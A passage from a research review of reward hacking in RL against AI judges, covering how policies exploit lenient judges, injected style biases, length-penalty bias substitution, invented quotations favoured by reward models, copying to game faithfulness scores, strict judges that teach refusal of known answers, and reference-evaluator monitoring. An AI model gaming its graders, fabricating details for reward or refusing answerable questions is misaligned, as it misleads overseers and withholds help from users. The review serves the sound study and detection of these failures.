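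The difference comes from the way GRPO rescales rewards within a group, here eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage (its rescaled reward) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

An exploit has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, the exploit's advantage is 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

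Exploits that the judge rejects have a negative advantage, so a pattern has a positive average advantage only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 61 percent of the time has an average advantage of about 0.9 on hard problems, where the overall acceptance rate is about 21 percent. On easy problems, where the overall rate is 64 percent, its average advantage is slightly below zero, so training gradually discourages it.

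The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two sources, and the researchers did not train on sets drawn from a single source. However, the calculation above doesn't depend on the source, and the gap in advantage persisted when they looked only at problems from one source.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

Worthless answers are easy to recognize. Biases toward a style are harder to study because a good answer can have the favoured style too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the bias is known exactly. One AI judge grades each output against a rubric, and a second checks for a particular feature. The proxy reward is

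$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and α is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. The clean reward serves as the reference reward, although the judge that assigns it may have biases of its own. On a small sample, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions. For each task, they tested four biases separately: particular words, a fixed format, friendly closing phrases and self-praise.

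The researchers define onset as the first step at which two measures each reach a threshold: the gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and the share of top-scoring outputs that contain the shortcut. Both are averaged over five steps. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all outputs earned the bonus. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. For most biases, the combinations gave similar onsets, but for the format bias the onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443 because that shortcut spread slowly.

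The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, beginning anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It never exploited the bias in the other two, which were friendly closings in instruction following and the fixed format in medical answers.

| Task | Added bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Final score on task benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
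| Instruction following | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical questions | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The odds ratio measures whether the shortcut tended to accompany good work during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful output divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. At an odds ratio of 0.53, a shortcut that appears in 20 percent of unsuccessful outputs would appear in only about 12 percent of successful ones. Exploitation generally began earlier for shortcuts with higher odds ratios. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training for good work also reinforces any shortcut that comes with it.

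Six runs are weak evidence for this rule, and a follow-up experiment undermines it. When the researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias had a higher odds ratio than the word bias but a much later onset at both bonuses, the opposite of what the rule predicts. They nonetheless concluded that the relationship held. The format was also harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent. This difficulty may have delayed the onset, and it probably explains why the format spread more slowly afterwards.

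All six exploited biases reduced what the policy learned about its task. The starting policy scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one, and training without an added bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All three biased instruction-following policies ended below the starting score. On medical questions, only the policy trained with a bias toward self-praise ended below the starting score, while the other two improved slightly. Self-praise took the longest to appear in both tasks but did the most damage.

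### What determines the timing

The two studies emphasize different causes, frequency and acceptance in one and association with good work in the other. The covariance theorem from Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy connects them. Under weak optimization, the share p of outputs with a shortcut grows in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\alpha + d)$$

where α is the bonus and d is the average clean reward of outputs with the shortcut minus that of outputs without it. If outputs with the shortcut are usually worse by 0.2, a bonus of 0.5 is effectively only 0.3. The odds ratio in CHERRL reflects d but not p. A shortcut that the policy almost never produces will spread slowly even if it accompanies excellent work, which is how Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the two biases that the policy never exploited.

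Each worthless answer in the exposure study takes the place of a real attempt, so the policy gains reward from it only if the judge accepts it more often than the attempts it replaces. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that multiplies propensity by the difference between the two acceptance rates. It was slightly better than exposure at predicting which patterns the policy would exploit, mainly because it correctly gave low scores to patterns on easy problems.

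Neither account predicts timing across different training setups. In *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), policies learned to write code in environments where they could earn full reward by exploiting weak tests. Across 325 runs, policies that cheated more often at the start did not necessarily reach the point of cheating in half their outputs any sooner. With the same starting policy, the onset of cheating changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and it also varied between repeated runs of the same setup. More attempts per problem tended to make onset earlier, probably because they made the policy more likely to find a rare exploit.

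Exploitation also tended to start earlier when the easiest problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the exploits the policy has found. This fits the effect of difficulty in the exposure study.

Their simulator learns from a few small runs how success on one problem changes behaviour on others. After fitting it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for 4-billion-parameter models with an error of 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for estimates from five real runs of the same setup. They then used the simulator to choose four problem orderings, which on average nearly doubled the time to onset in real training.

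These results are compatible with the exposure study, which compared patterns within a single run, so the learning rate and problem order were the same for all of them. But step numbers from the three studies are not comparable, because they use different thresholds for exploitation. A shortcut that appears in 10 percent of outputs could count as exploited under Lyu and colleagues' definition, while CHERRL's definition requires roughly a fifth of outputs and SimHack's requires half.

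### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers can correct for a known bias in a reward model, for instance by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a correction may only move the problem to another feature. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a leading public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of an answer, and repeated each setting four times.

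| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

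Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A simple case from their proofs suggests a slightly different picture. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that these features are normally distributed in the starting policy's outputs. If a developer subtracts λ times the length from the reward, the average of any other feature φ changes by

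$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},\ \varphi)$$

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty and the covariance is taken over the starting policy's outputs. The weight that the reward model gives to φ does not appear. If longer answers contain more hedging, a length penalty makes the policy more confident even if the reward model is indifferent to confidence. The fall in trivia accuracy could have a similar cause, for example if the policy saved tokens by leaving out useful reasoning. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

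The formula also shows why tests on a fixed set of answers can miss the problem. The same correction to the same reward model can succeed or fail depending on which features occur together in the starting policy's outputs. The researchers prove this by constructing four starting policies, using length and confidence as examples of features that should not affect the reward.

| Longer outputs of the starting policy are | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
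|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, but no more confident | None | Rises | Success |
| Worse and more confident | Falls | Rises | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly better and more confident | Falls | Falls slightly | Bias substitution |
| Better, but no more confident | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

Any score that depends only on the fixed answers is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows each answer's true quality. Under this definition, substitution includes any shift, up or down, in another irrelevant feature when quality fails to improve. The proof requires the fixed answers to come from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy, a developer can reweight them to estimate what training will do, though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours outputs that were originally rare. The safer test is to optimize a policy against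 the corrected reward, at least with best-of-n, and measure both quality and several features the correction did not target.

Re-tests of published corrections gave mixed results. One method adjusts reward models to remove the effect of length from their scores. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 with answers to all prompts pooled. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction made the four strongest reward models prefer shorter answers on a set of general requests, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers. On mathematics problems, it strengthened the same four models' preference for longer answers.

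*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a different correction, using linear probes to remove a bias from a reward model's internal activations. In the re-test, this improved quality with four of the five reward models. Correcting one bias can therefore work, but the result has to be checked for each reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that quality improved after optimization but did not measure a full set of other features, so some of these corrections may have worked but had an unnoticed side effect.

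A length penalty could plausibly increase sycophancy, because sycophantic responses may be shorter. Among 14,375 responses to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

### Automated searches for reward model biases

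Measuring side effects requires knowing which features to measure. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to search for these features. One model looks at sampled answers and their rewards and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average while a stronger AI judge prefers the answers without it. The search keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations on them and repeats.

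They applied this search to a highly ranked public reward model with 8 billion parameters, using prompts on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up on new prompts. In answers about politics, the reward model favoured triple spaces between words. The search found this preference by luck, after a typing error in one sampled answer led it to try variations on spelling and spacing.

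A more worrying bias found in the search was that the reward model favoured invented quotations from officials when users asked about events that had never happened. The researchers then tested false but plausible details more broadly. These details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a 92 percent chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the AI judge preferred the answers with them only 16 percent of the time. This bias may help explain why Wen and colleagues' policies learned to invent evidence, although their experiments used different reward models.

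He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They test each explanation in both directions, by adding the supposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Training on the results raised the share that passed both tests, but only to 38–48 percent, depending on the models involved, so most explanations are still unreliable unless tested. They also used the explanations to create training data that corrects the reward model, and report better results on bias benchmarks, but benchmarks with fixed answers cannot rule out bias substitution.

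*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) takes a third approach, which doesn't depend on sampled answers. It scores every token in a model's vocabulary as if it were a complete answer, then compares the highest- and lowest-scoring words. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed systematically in the values they favoured. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data, so some biases come from the underlying language model rather than the raters.

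These searches measure how strongly an evaluator favours a feature, which only partly determines whether a policy will learn to produce it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because its outputs may be too unlike the ones that trigger them. Triple spacing is probably one such bias. Invented details are a more realistic risk because language models already produce them.

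## Training directly against an AI judge: what was measured

Lyu and colleagues seeded their policies with worthless answers, and Wang, Hao and colleagues added a chosen bias to the reward. Both steps made exploitation easier to study, but a developer who trains against an AI judge does neither. The judge has its own errors, and the developer usually does not know in advance which of them the policy will learn to exploit.

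### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using an AI judge's weighted rubric scores as the reward. They trained the model twice for each subject, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10 percent of medical criteria and 20 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge wrongly credited about 5 percent in both subjects.

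Three frontier models that played no part in training served as reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between the proxy and reference rewards comes from the judges.

The weak judge's scores were already too high before training, so the gap alone doesn't show what the policy is learning. To find out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart, using 300 test prompts per subject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it at one checkpoint after failing it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by rubric weight, that all three reference judges reject:

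$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c\, u_c}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}$$

Here C is the set of newly credited criteria across all test prompts, w is a criterion's weight, and u is 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion and 0 otherwise. If the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the first is the only one that all three reference judges reject, the rate is 50 percent.

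Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The proxy reward climbed steeply in both subjects, while the reference reward rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together, and the exploitation rate ranged from 15 to 21 percent in medicine and from 19 to 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. In repeats of the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

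The researchers call these rates lower bounds, because a wrong credit doesn't count if even one reference judge accepts it. But a rate can be high even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the judge. Some criteria pass at one checkpoint and fail at another only because the responses vary a little, and this probably happens most where the judge is unsure and often wrong. The rate can also rise because real improvement is slowing. If the reference judges reject 39 new credits in every interval while the other new credits fall from 61 to 21, the rate rises from 39 to 65 percent without any increase in wrong credits. The comparison with the strong judge is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

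Quality also fell on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with synthetic labels, but here it came from the real errors of the weak judge, which developers might well choose because it is cheap. Mahmoud and colleagues had the budget for only one run per setting, so quality could easily peak at a different step in a repeat.

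### What the judges wrongly credited

Across the four runs, the reference judges unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each error and then grouped the descriptions.

In 36.0 percent of cases, the judge passed a response that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might accept a response that names a drug when the criterion asks for the drug and its dose. In 34.6 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated, for instance by inferring a claim from context. In the remaining 29.4 percent, it matched the response to the criterion too loosely, accepting a related concept or any discussion of the right topic.

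These shares hardly changed during training, and they were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. In the exposure study, one type of worthless answer usually became dominant, but here the policy gained more wrong credit of every kind. This probably happened without any specific exploit, since a response that touches on more topics gives the judge more chances to award credit wrongly.

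A more accurate judge helped in this experiment, but accuracy is not the only property that matters for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judges that passed or failed each criterion with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, ratings made its judgments less accurate in all four settings, yet the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties. A group of responses that all have the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal, and ratings can separate responses that pass the same criteria.

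Most of the differences were small, and the policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also measured success with a stronger judge that applied rubrics, so their test could not detect faults in the rubrics.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by having the reference judges compare each trained policy with the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

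On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Overall quality fell in all four runs, though less under the strong judge.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric |
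|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21% | −0.95 |
| Science | Weak | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| Science | Strong | 19–28% | −0.31 |

A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for including specified content or formatting. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that a response meets by including a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or that forbid something carried only 8.6 percent. Rubric writers can hardly list every way an answer could mislead or ramble, though they can list what a good one should include.

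Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent and lowered the share for the other type from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Weighted by each type's share of the rubric, the gain added about 13 points of reward and the loss subtracted about 0.2. The policy's responses became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers did not train on a rebalanced rubric, so the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational.

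The judges without the rubric may also be biased. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 penalize padding, and conciseness had the largest drop here. A bias against long answers can't explain everything, because the number of incorrect claims also rose. The reference judges agree with human experts on single criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another, but this doesn't show that their overall preferences match those of doctors or patients.

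HealthBench scores kept rising in the strong-judge run even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The benchmark was a useful check on the weak judge because it did not depend on that judge's verdicts. But presence criteria carry 76.1 percent of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, so a policy can also raise its HealthBench score by learning to include more. Checking a rubric-trained policy with another rubric may therefore miss flaws that neither rubric covers.

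### Errors about single answers

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance studied which errors learned from a judge carry over when a policy answers new questions without that judge. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

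Some runs used an answer key as the grader, while others used an AI judge that was given only the question and the answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Policies trained with this judge learned to answer nearly every question. After training with it, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

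The lenient judge taught Llama errors specific to the training questions, rather than false beliefs that spread to other questions. On training questions, judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so the policies had learned the particular errors that their judges rewarded. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 or 36 percent of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The harm on new questions arose because the policy had not learned when to say "I don't know".

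Correct verdicts about single answers carried over to new questions just as poorly. The researchers compared each trained policy with a simple rule that samples 32 answers from the untrained model and abstains where they agree least. Policies trained with the answer key or with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge did no better than this rule. The researchers estimated that the grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. A reward can only select among answers that the policy already gives, and knowing the capital of one country does not help with the capital of another.

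### Errors about a kind of question

Yue and Vance made the Qwen judge stricter by raising its threshold until it accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. Before training against this judge, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire. After training, it refused to name 98 percent of them, although none had appeared in the training data. It still answered almost all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

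Llama could still answer most of the questions it had refused. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the correct capital for 94 percent of them.

The training data contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, and the strict threshold required more than 0.98.

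To confirm that these few verdicts were the cause, the researchers replaced the judge with a grader that copied the rejections of another judge, based on Mistral-Nemo-12B. They then changed only the grader's verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | New capitals of former states refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
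| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. The effect did not require a very strict grader. When the grader accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, changing the same 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5 to 90 percent.

The reward for "I don't know" helps explain why such a small number of verdicts mattered. If the grader rejected four correct answers and the five that Llama got wrong, it accepted 8 of the 17. Answering such questions then earned 0.47 on average, compared with 0.5 for refusing, so a policy that treats all these questions alike earns more by refusing them all.

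This would also explain why the policies became more extreme than their judges. At the strict threshold, the judges accepted between 13 and 45 percent of correct answers about former states and between 54 and 92 percent of those about present-day states. Answering becomes worthwhile at 50 percent acceptance, which lies between the two ranges. Llama refused to name 89 to 98 percent of the capitals of former states and only 1 to 6 percent of those of present-day states.

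The policy can recognize a former state from the question, so it can apply what it learned to new questions. It can also recognize the form of its own answers, so a preference for a form spreads just as easily. A grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Learning a preferred form is sometimes useful. After training with a judge based on OLMo-2-13B, Llama answered one dataset in full sentences and correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

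### Why ordinary measurements and voting missed the loss

Accuracy and abstention rates don't show when a policy has stopped answering one category of question, because any strict grader makes a policy refuse some questions it could answer. Yue and Vance compared policies trained against the judges with policies that were trained on random rejections and abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained policies refused 25.5 that they could answer, and the others refused 26.6, but the judge-trained policies concentrated their refusals on the kinds of question their judges doubted.

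Good overall results at a moderate threshold can hide a model's refusal to give answers it knows. When the Qwen judge accepted about as many answers as the answer key, Llama gave only a third as many wrong answers as at the default threshold, and its true reward was almost unchanged. But it also refused to name 42 percent of the capitals of former states that it knew. The researchers found this only because they tested that category separately.

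A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, caused almost the same loss. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and the policies refused 85 and 95 percent of prompts in the category. The judges shared most of these errors. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time.

The researchers had better results with a grader that was not biased toward particular kinds of question. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy itself. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the real answer key, and they refused only 9 to 11 percent of questions about the capitals of former states. The method works less well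 for an overconfident model. Qwen2.5 fell 3.4 points short on one dataset because many of the answers that at least 20 of its samples agreed on were wrong. Finding a suitable cutoff therefore requires some labelled data.

Besides capitals, a second category was affected. On separate questions asking which country something is in, Llama refused 83 percent of those it had known with near certainty, compared with 42 percent after training with equally strict random rejections. Both categories come from the same dataset, and all the answers were short. The finding that errors about single answers stay local may also depend on the KL penalty, which was fairly strong. Without it, 22 to 94 percent of the policies' answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

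### Copying instead of answering

A judge that applies its criterion correctly can still reward useless answers if the criterion covers only part of the task. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a system answers questions from retrieved documents, and judges often score its answers for faithfulness, meaning how well the documents support them. A sentence copied from a document is fully supported even if it doesn't answer the question.

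Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained such systems with GRPO and a related algorithm, GDPO. The reward came from low-compute word-matching measures that stood in for the judges' criteria, and no judge was used in training. Several of these measures rewarded overlap between the answer and the documents, and the policies learned to copy. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, their accuracy averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. Across twelve retrained policies, more copying was associated with lower accuracy (correlation −0.74). A faithfulness judge would still have rated the copied text highly.

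Much of this loss comes from missing answers, because Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself. When a policy gave its answer before copying, the response still contained the answer, and the copied text only added clutter. Another behavior, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy.

The copying also disrupted the evaluation. RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic score for retrieval-augmented systems, returned no result for 28 to 41 percent of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 percent for the untrained model. An average over the scored answers therefore leaves out many of the ones a developer most needs to see.

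The policies never trained on a judge's verdicts, so the experiment is better evidence of a flaw in the criterion than of how a particular judge fails. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its reward was the share of sentences in an answer that an automatic checker marked as supported by the documents, and this reward also encouraged copying.

Simple penalties did not solve the problem in either study. Nagori found that a penalty on badly formatted outputs, a common defence against gaming, raised the copy rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for cleaning alone. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions and its answers became shorter and emptier. A penalty on copying made the policy decline most questions. This resembles the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues described.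 *Copying Is Not Grounding* instead proposes a reward that credits only supported sentences that the policy wrote itself.

### How the faults differ

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). They concluded, in line with the exposure study, that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. In one controlled experiment they describe, training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

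The two studies of lenient judges seem to conflict on whether a judge's wrong approvals affect new questions. Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation on prompts the policy had never trained on, so their weak judge's errors clearly carried over. The results probably differ because the judges made different kinds of errors. Whether a short answer names the right person is a separate fact for each question, but covering half of a criterion, or mentioning a topic without making the required claim, is a way of writing that a policy can use on any prompt. Leniency may therefore do more lasting damage in open-ended tasks, although Yue and Vance did not test any.

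An overly strict judge does harm in a different way. The policy gains nothing when the judge wrongly rejects an answer, and can only avoid the questions where rejections are common. The exploitation rate would not reflect this avoidance, because it counts only wrong approvals. Raising a judge's threshold can therefore lower measured exploitation while the policy learns to avoid subjects on which it could answer correctly.

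An incomplete rubric can reward worse answers even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge made far fewer errors than their weak one, but the policy trained against it still learned to write longer medical answers with more false claims. A judge that applied the same rubric perfectly would also have rewarded length and coverage and given almost no weight to accuracy.

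## Detecting divergence with a second evaluator

Mahmoud and colleagues could tell that their weak judge overstated the policy's progress because three other models graded the same answers. During a run, most developers see only curves of the proxy reward, the KL divergence from the starting policy and the length of outputs, and each of these curves can look the same in a good run and a bad one.

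### What the dashboard leaves open

Optimization pushes the proxy reward up whether or not output quality improves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science rubrics three times, once with the full rubrics and twice with a random share of the criteria removed at each step. Late in training, the three runs had similar training rewards of 94.8, 96.3 and 95.7 percent. A stronger judge that was not used in training gave the same policies 50.4, 56.8 and 57.4 percent on new questions.

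Testing on new prompts does not reveal divergence if the training judge still does the scoring. In a medical run with the full rubrics, the training judge's scores on prompts from a separate benchmark climbed to 72 percent long after the stronger judge's scores had begun to fall.

KL divergence does not show whether the policy has improved. In the earlier sycophancy example, it was about 1 after the share of agreeing answers rose from 30 to 96 percent. The same rise in the share of accurate answers would give the same figure.

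Answers often grow longer when a policy exploits its evaluator, but length is not a reliable sign of exploitation. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), answers grew longer during training without any rise in reward, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average as the policy learned to fool it.

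The training loss is also unreliable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that corrupted the gradients while the loss fell normally.

### Scoring checkpoints with a reference evaluator

A better check is to have a reference evaluator, which is not used in training, score the policy as it changes. Before the run, the developer sets aside a fixed set of prompts and fixes the sampling settings and the reference evaluator's version and instructions. The policy answers every prompt before training and again at each saved checkpoint. The reference evaluator and the training evaluator both score the answers, and the developer plots the two scores and the gap between them. If the reference evaluator's score peaks and then keeps falling while the training evaluator's score rises, the developer stops the run and goes back to the checkpoint at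 the peak.

Yang and colleagues compared scores from two evaluators every 20 steps in their medical run, using 1,000 prompts with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference reward peaked at 31.2 percent. It averaged 28.2 percent between steps 400 and 600.

The decline in the science run was much steeper, from a peak of 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600. Removing random criteria reduced the decline, but stopping training near the peak would have helped more. The ordinary policy's peak score was about 10 points higher than the better of the other two policies' late-training averages.

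The size of the gap between the two curves means little by itself, because a judge that is too lenient by a constant amount produces a gap from the first step. Yang and colleagues therefore looked only at how the curves moved. Lyu and colleagues likewise measured exploitation as a rise from step 0, so that the judge's initial errors did not count.

Whether the reference evaluator's score rises matters more than its gap from the training judge's score, because the gap can widen while the agents improve. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained computer-using agents against several AI judges and checked every attempt with the rule-based tests of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. With one judge, CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge and by 5.1 according to the rules, so most of the apparent gain was false, but the agents did improve. Another judge, OS-Themis, was too strict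 throughout, with a pass rate 16.9 points below the rule-based one at the start and 13.9 points below at the end.

A reference curve can also be flat because the training setup would not improve the policy even with a perfect reward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found no detectable improvement in accuracy on new problems in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The researchers then repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. One policy improved, so the judge was probably responsible for its earlier stall. A smaller policy still did not improve, so its flat curve gives no evidence about the judge. These control runs were short, with only two repeats each.

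The same experiment shows why the sampling settings matter. Accuracy on the training samples rose early in the runs, but in the cases the researchers checked, this was mostly because the policies had begun to give their most likely answers more often. The accuracy of the most likely answers hardly changed.

### Cost, frequency and noise

Yang and colleagues trained against the weaker judge because the stronger one cost about 20 times as much. If a run scores 1,024 outputs per step with the weaker judge, scoring 1,000 outputs with the stronger judge every 20 steps would roughly double the grading cost, while scoring 200 would raise it by about a fifth.

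Measuring less often saves money but can miss the onset. The earliest shortcut in the CHERRL experiments began to spread at step 68, so a developer who measured every 100 steps would have found it already established.

Using fewer prompts makes the peak harder to see. Suppose the difference between two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 30 points. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.9 points with 1,000 prompts and 2.1 points with 200. A decline of 3 points, like the one in the medical run, would be clear with 1,000 prompts but could easily be chance with 200. Giving every checkpoint the same prompts helps because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

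Smoothing reduces noise but adds delay. *SeekJudge* used a moving average with a weight of 0.95 in runs of only 75 steps. If that weight applies to the previous average, as is usual, the smoothed curve lags about 19 steps behind a steady trend.

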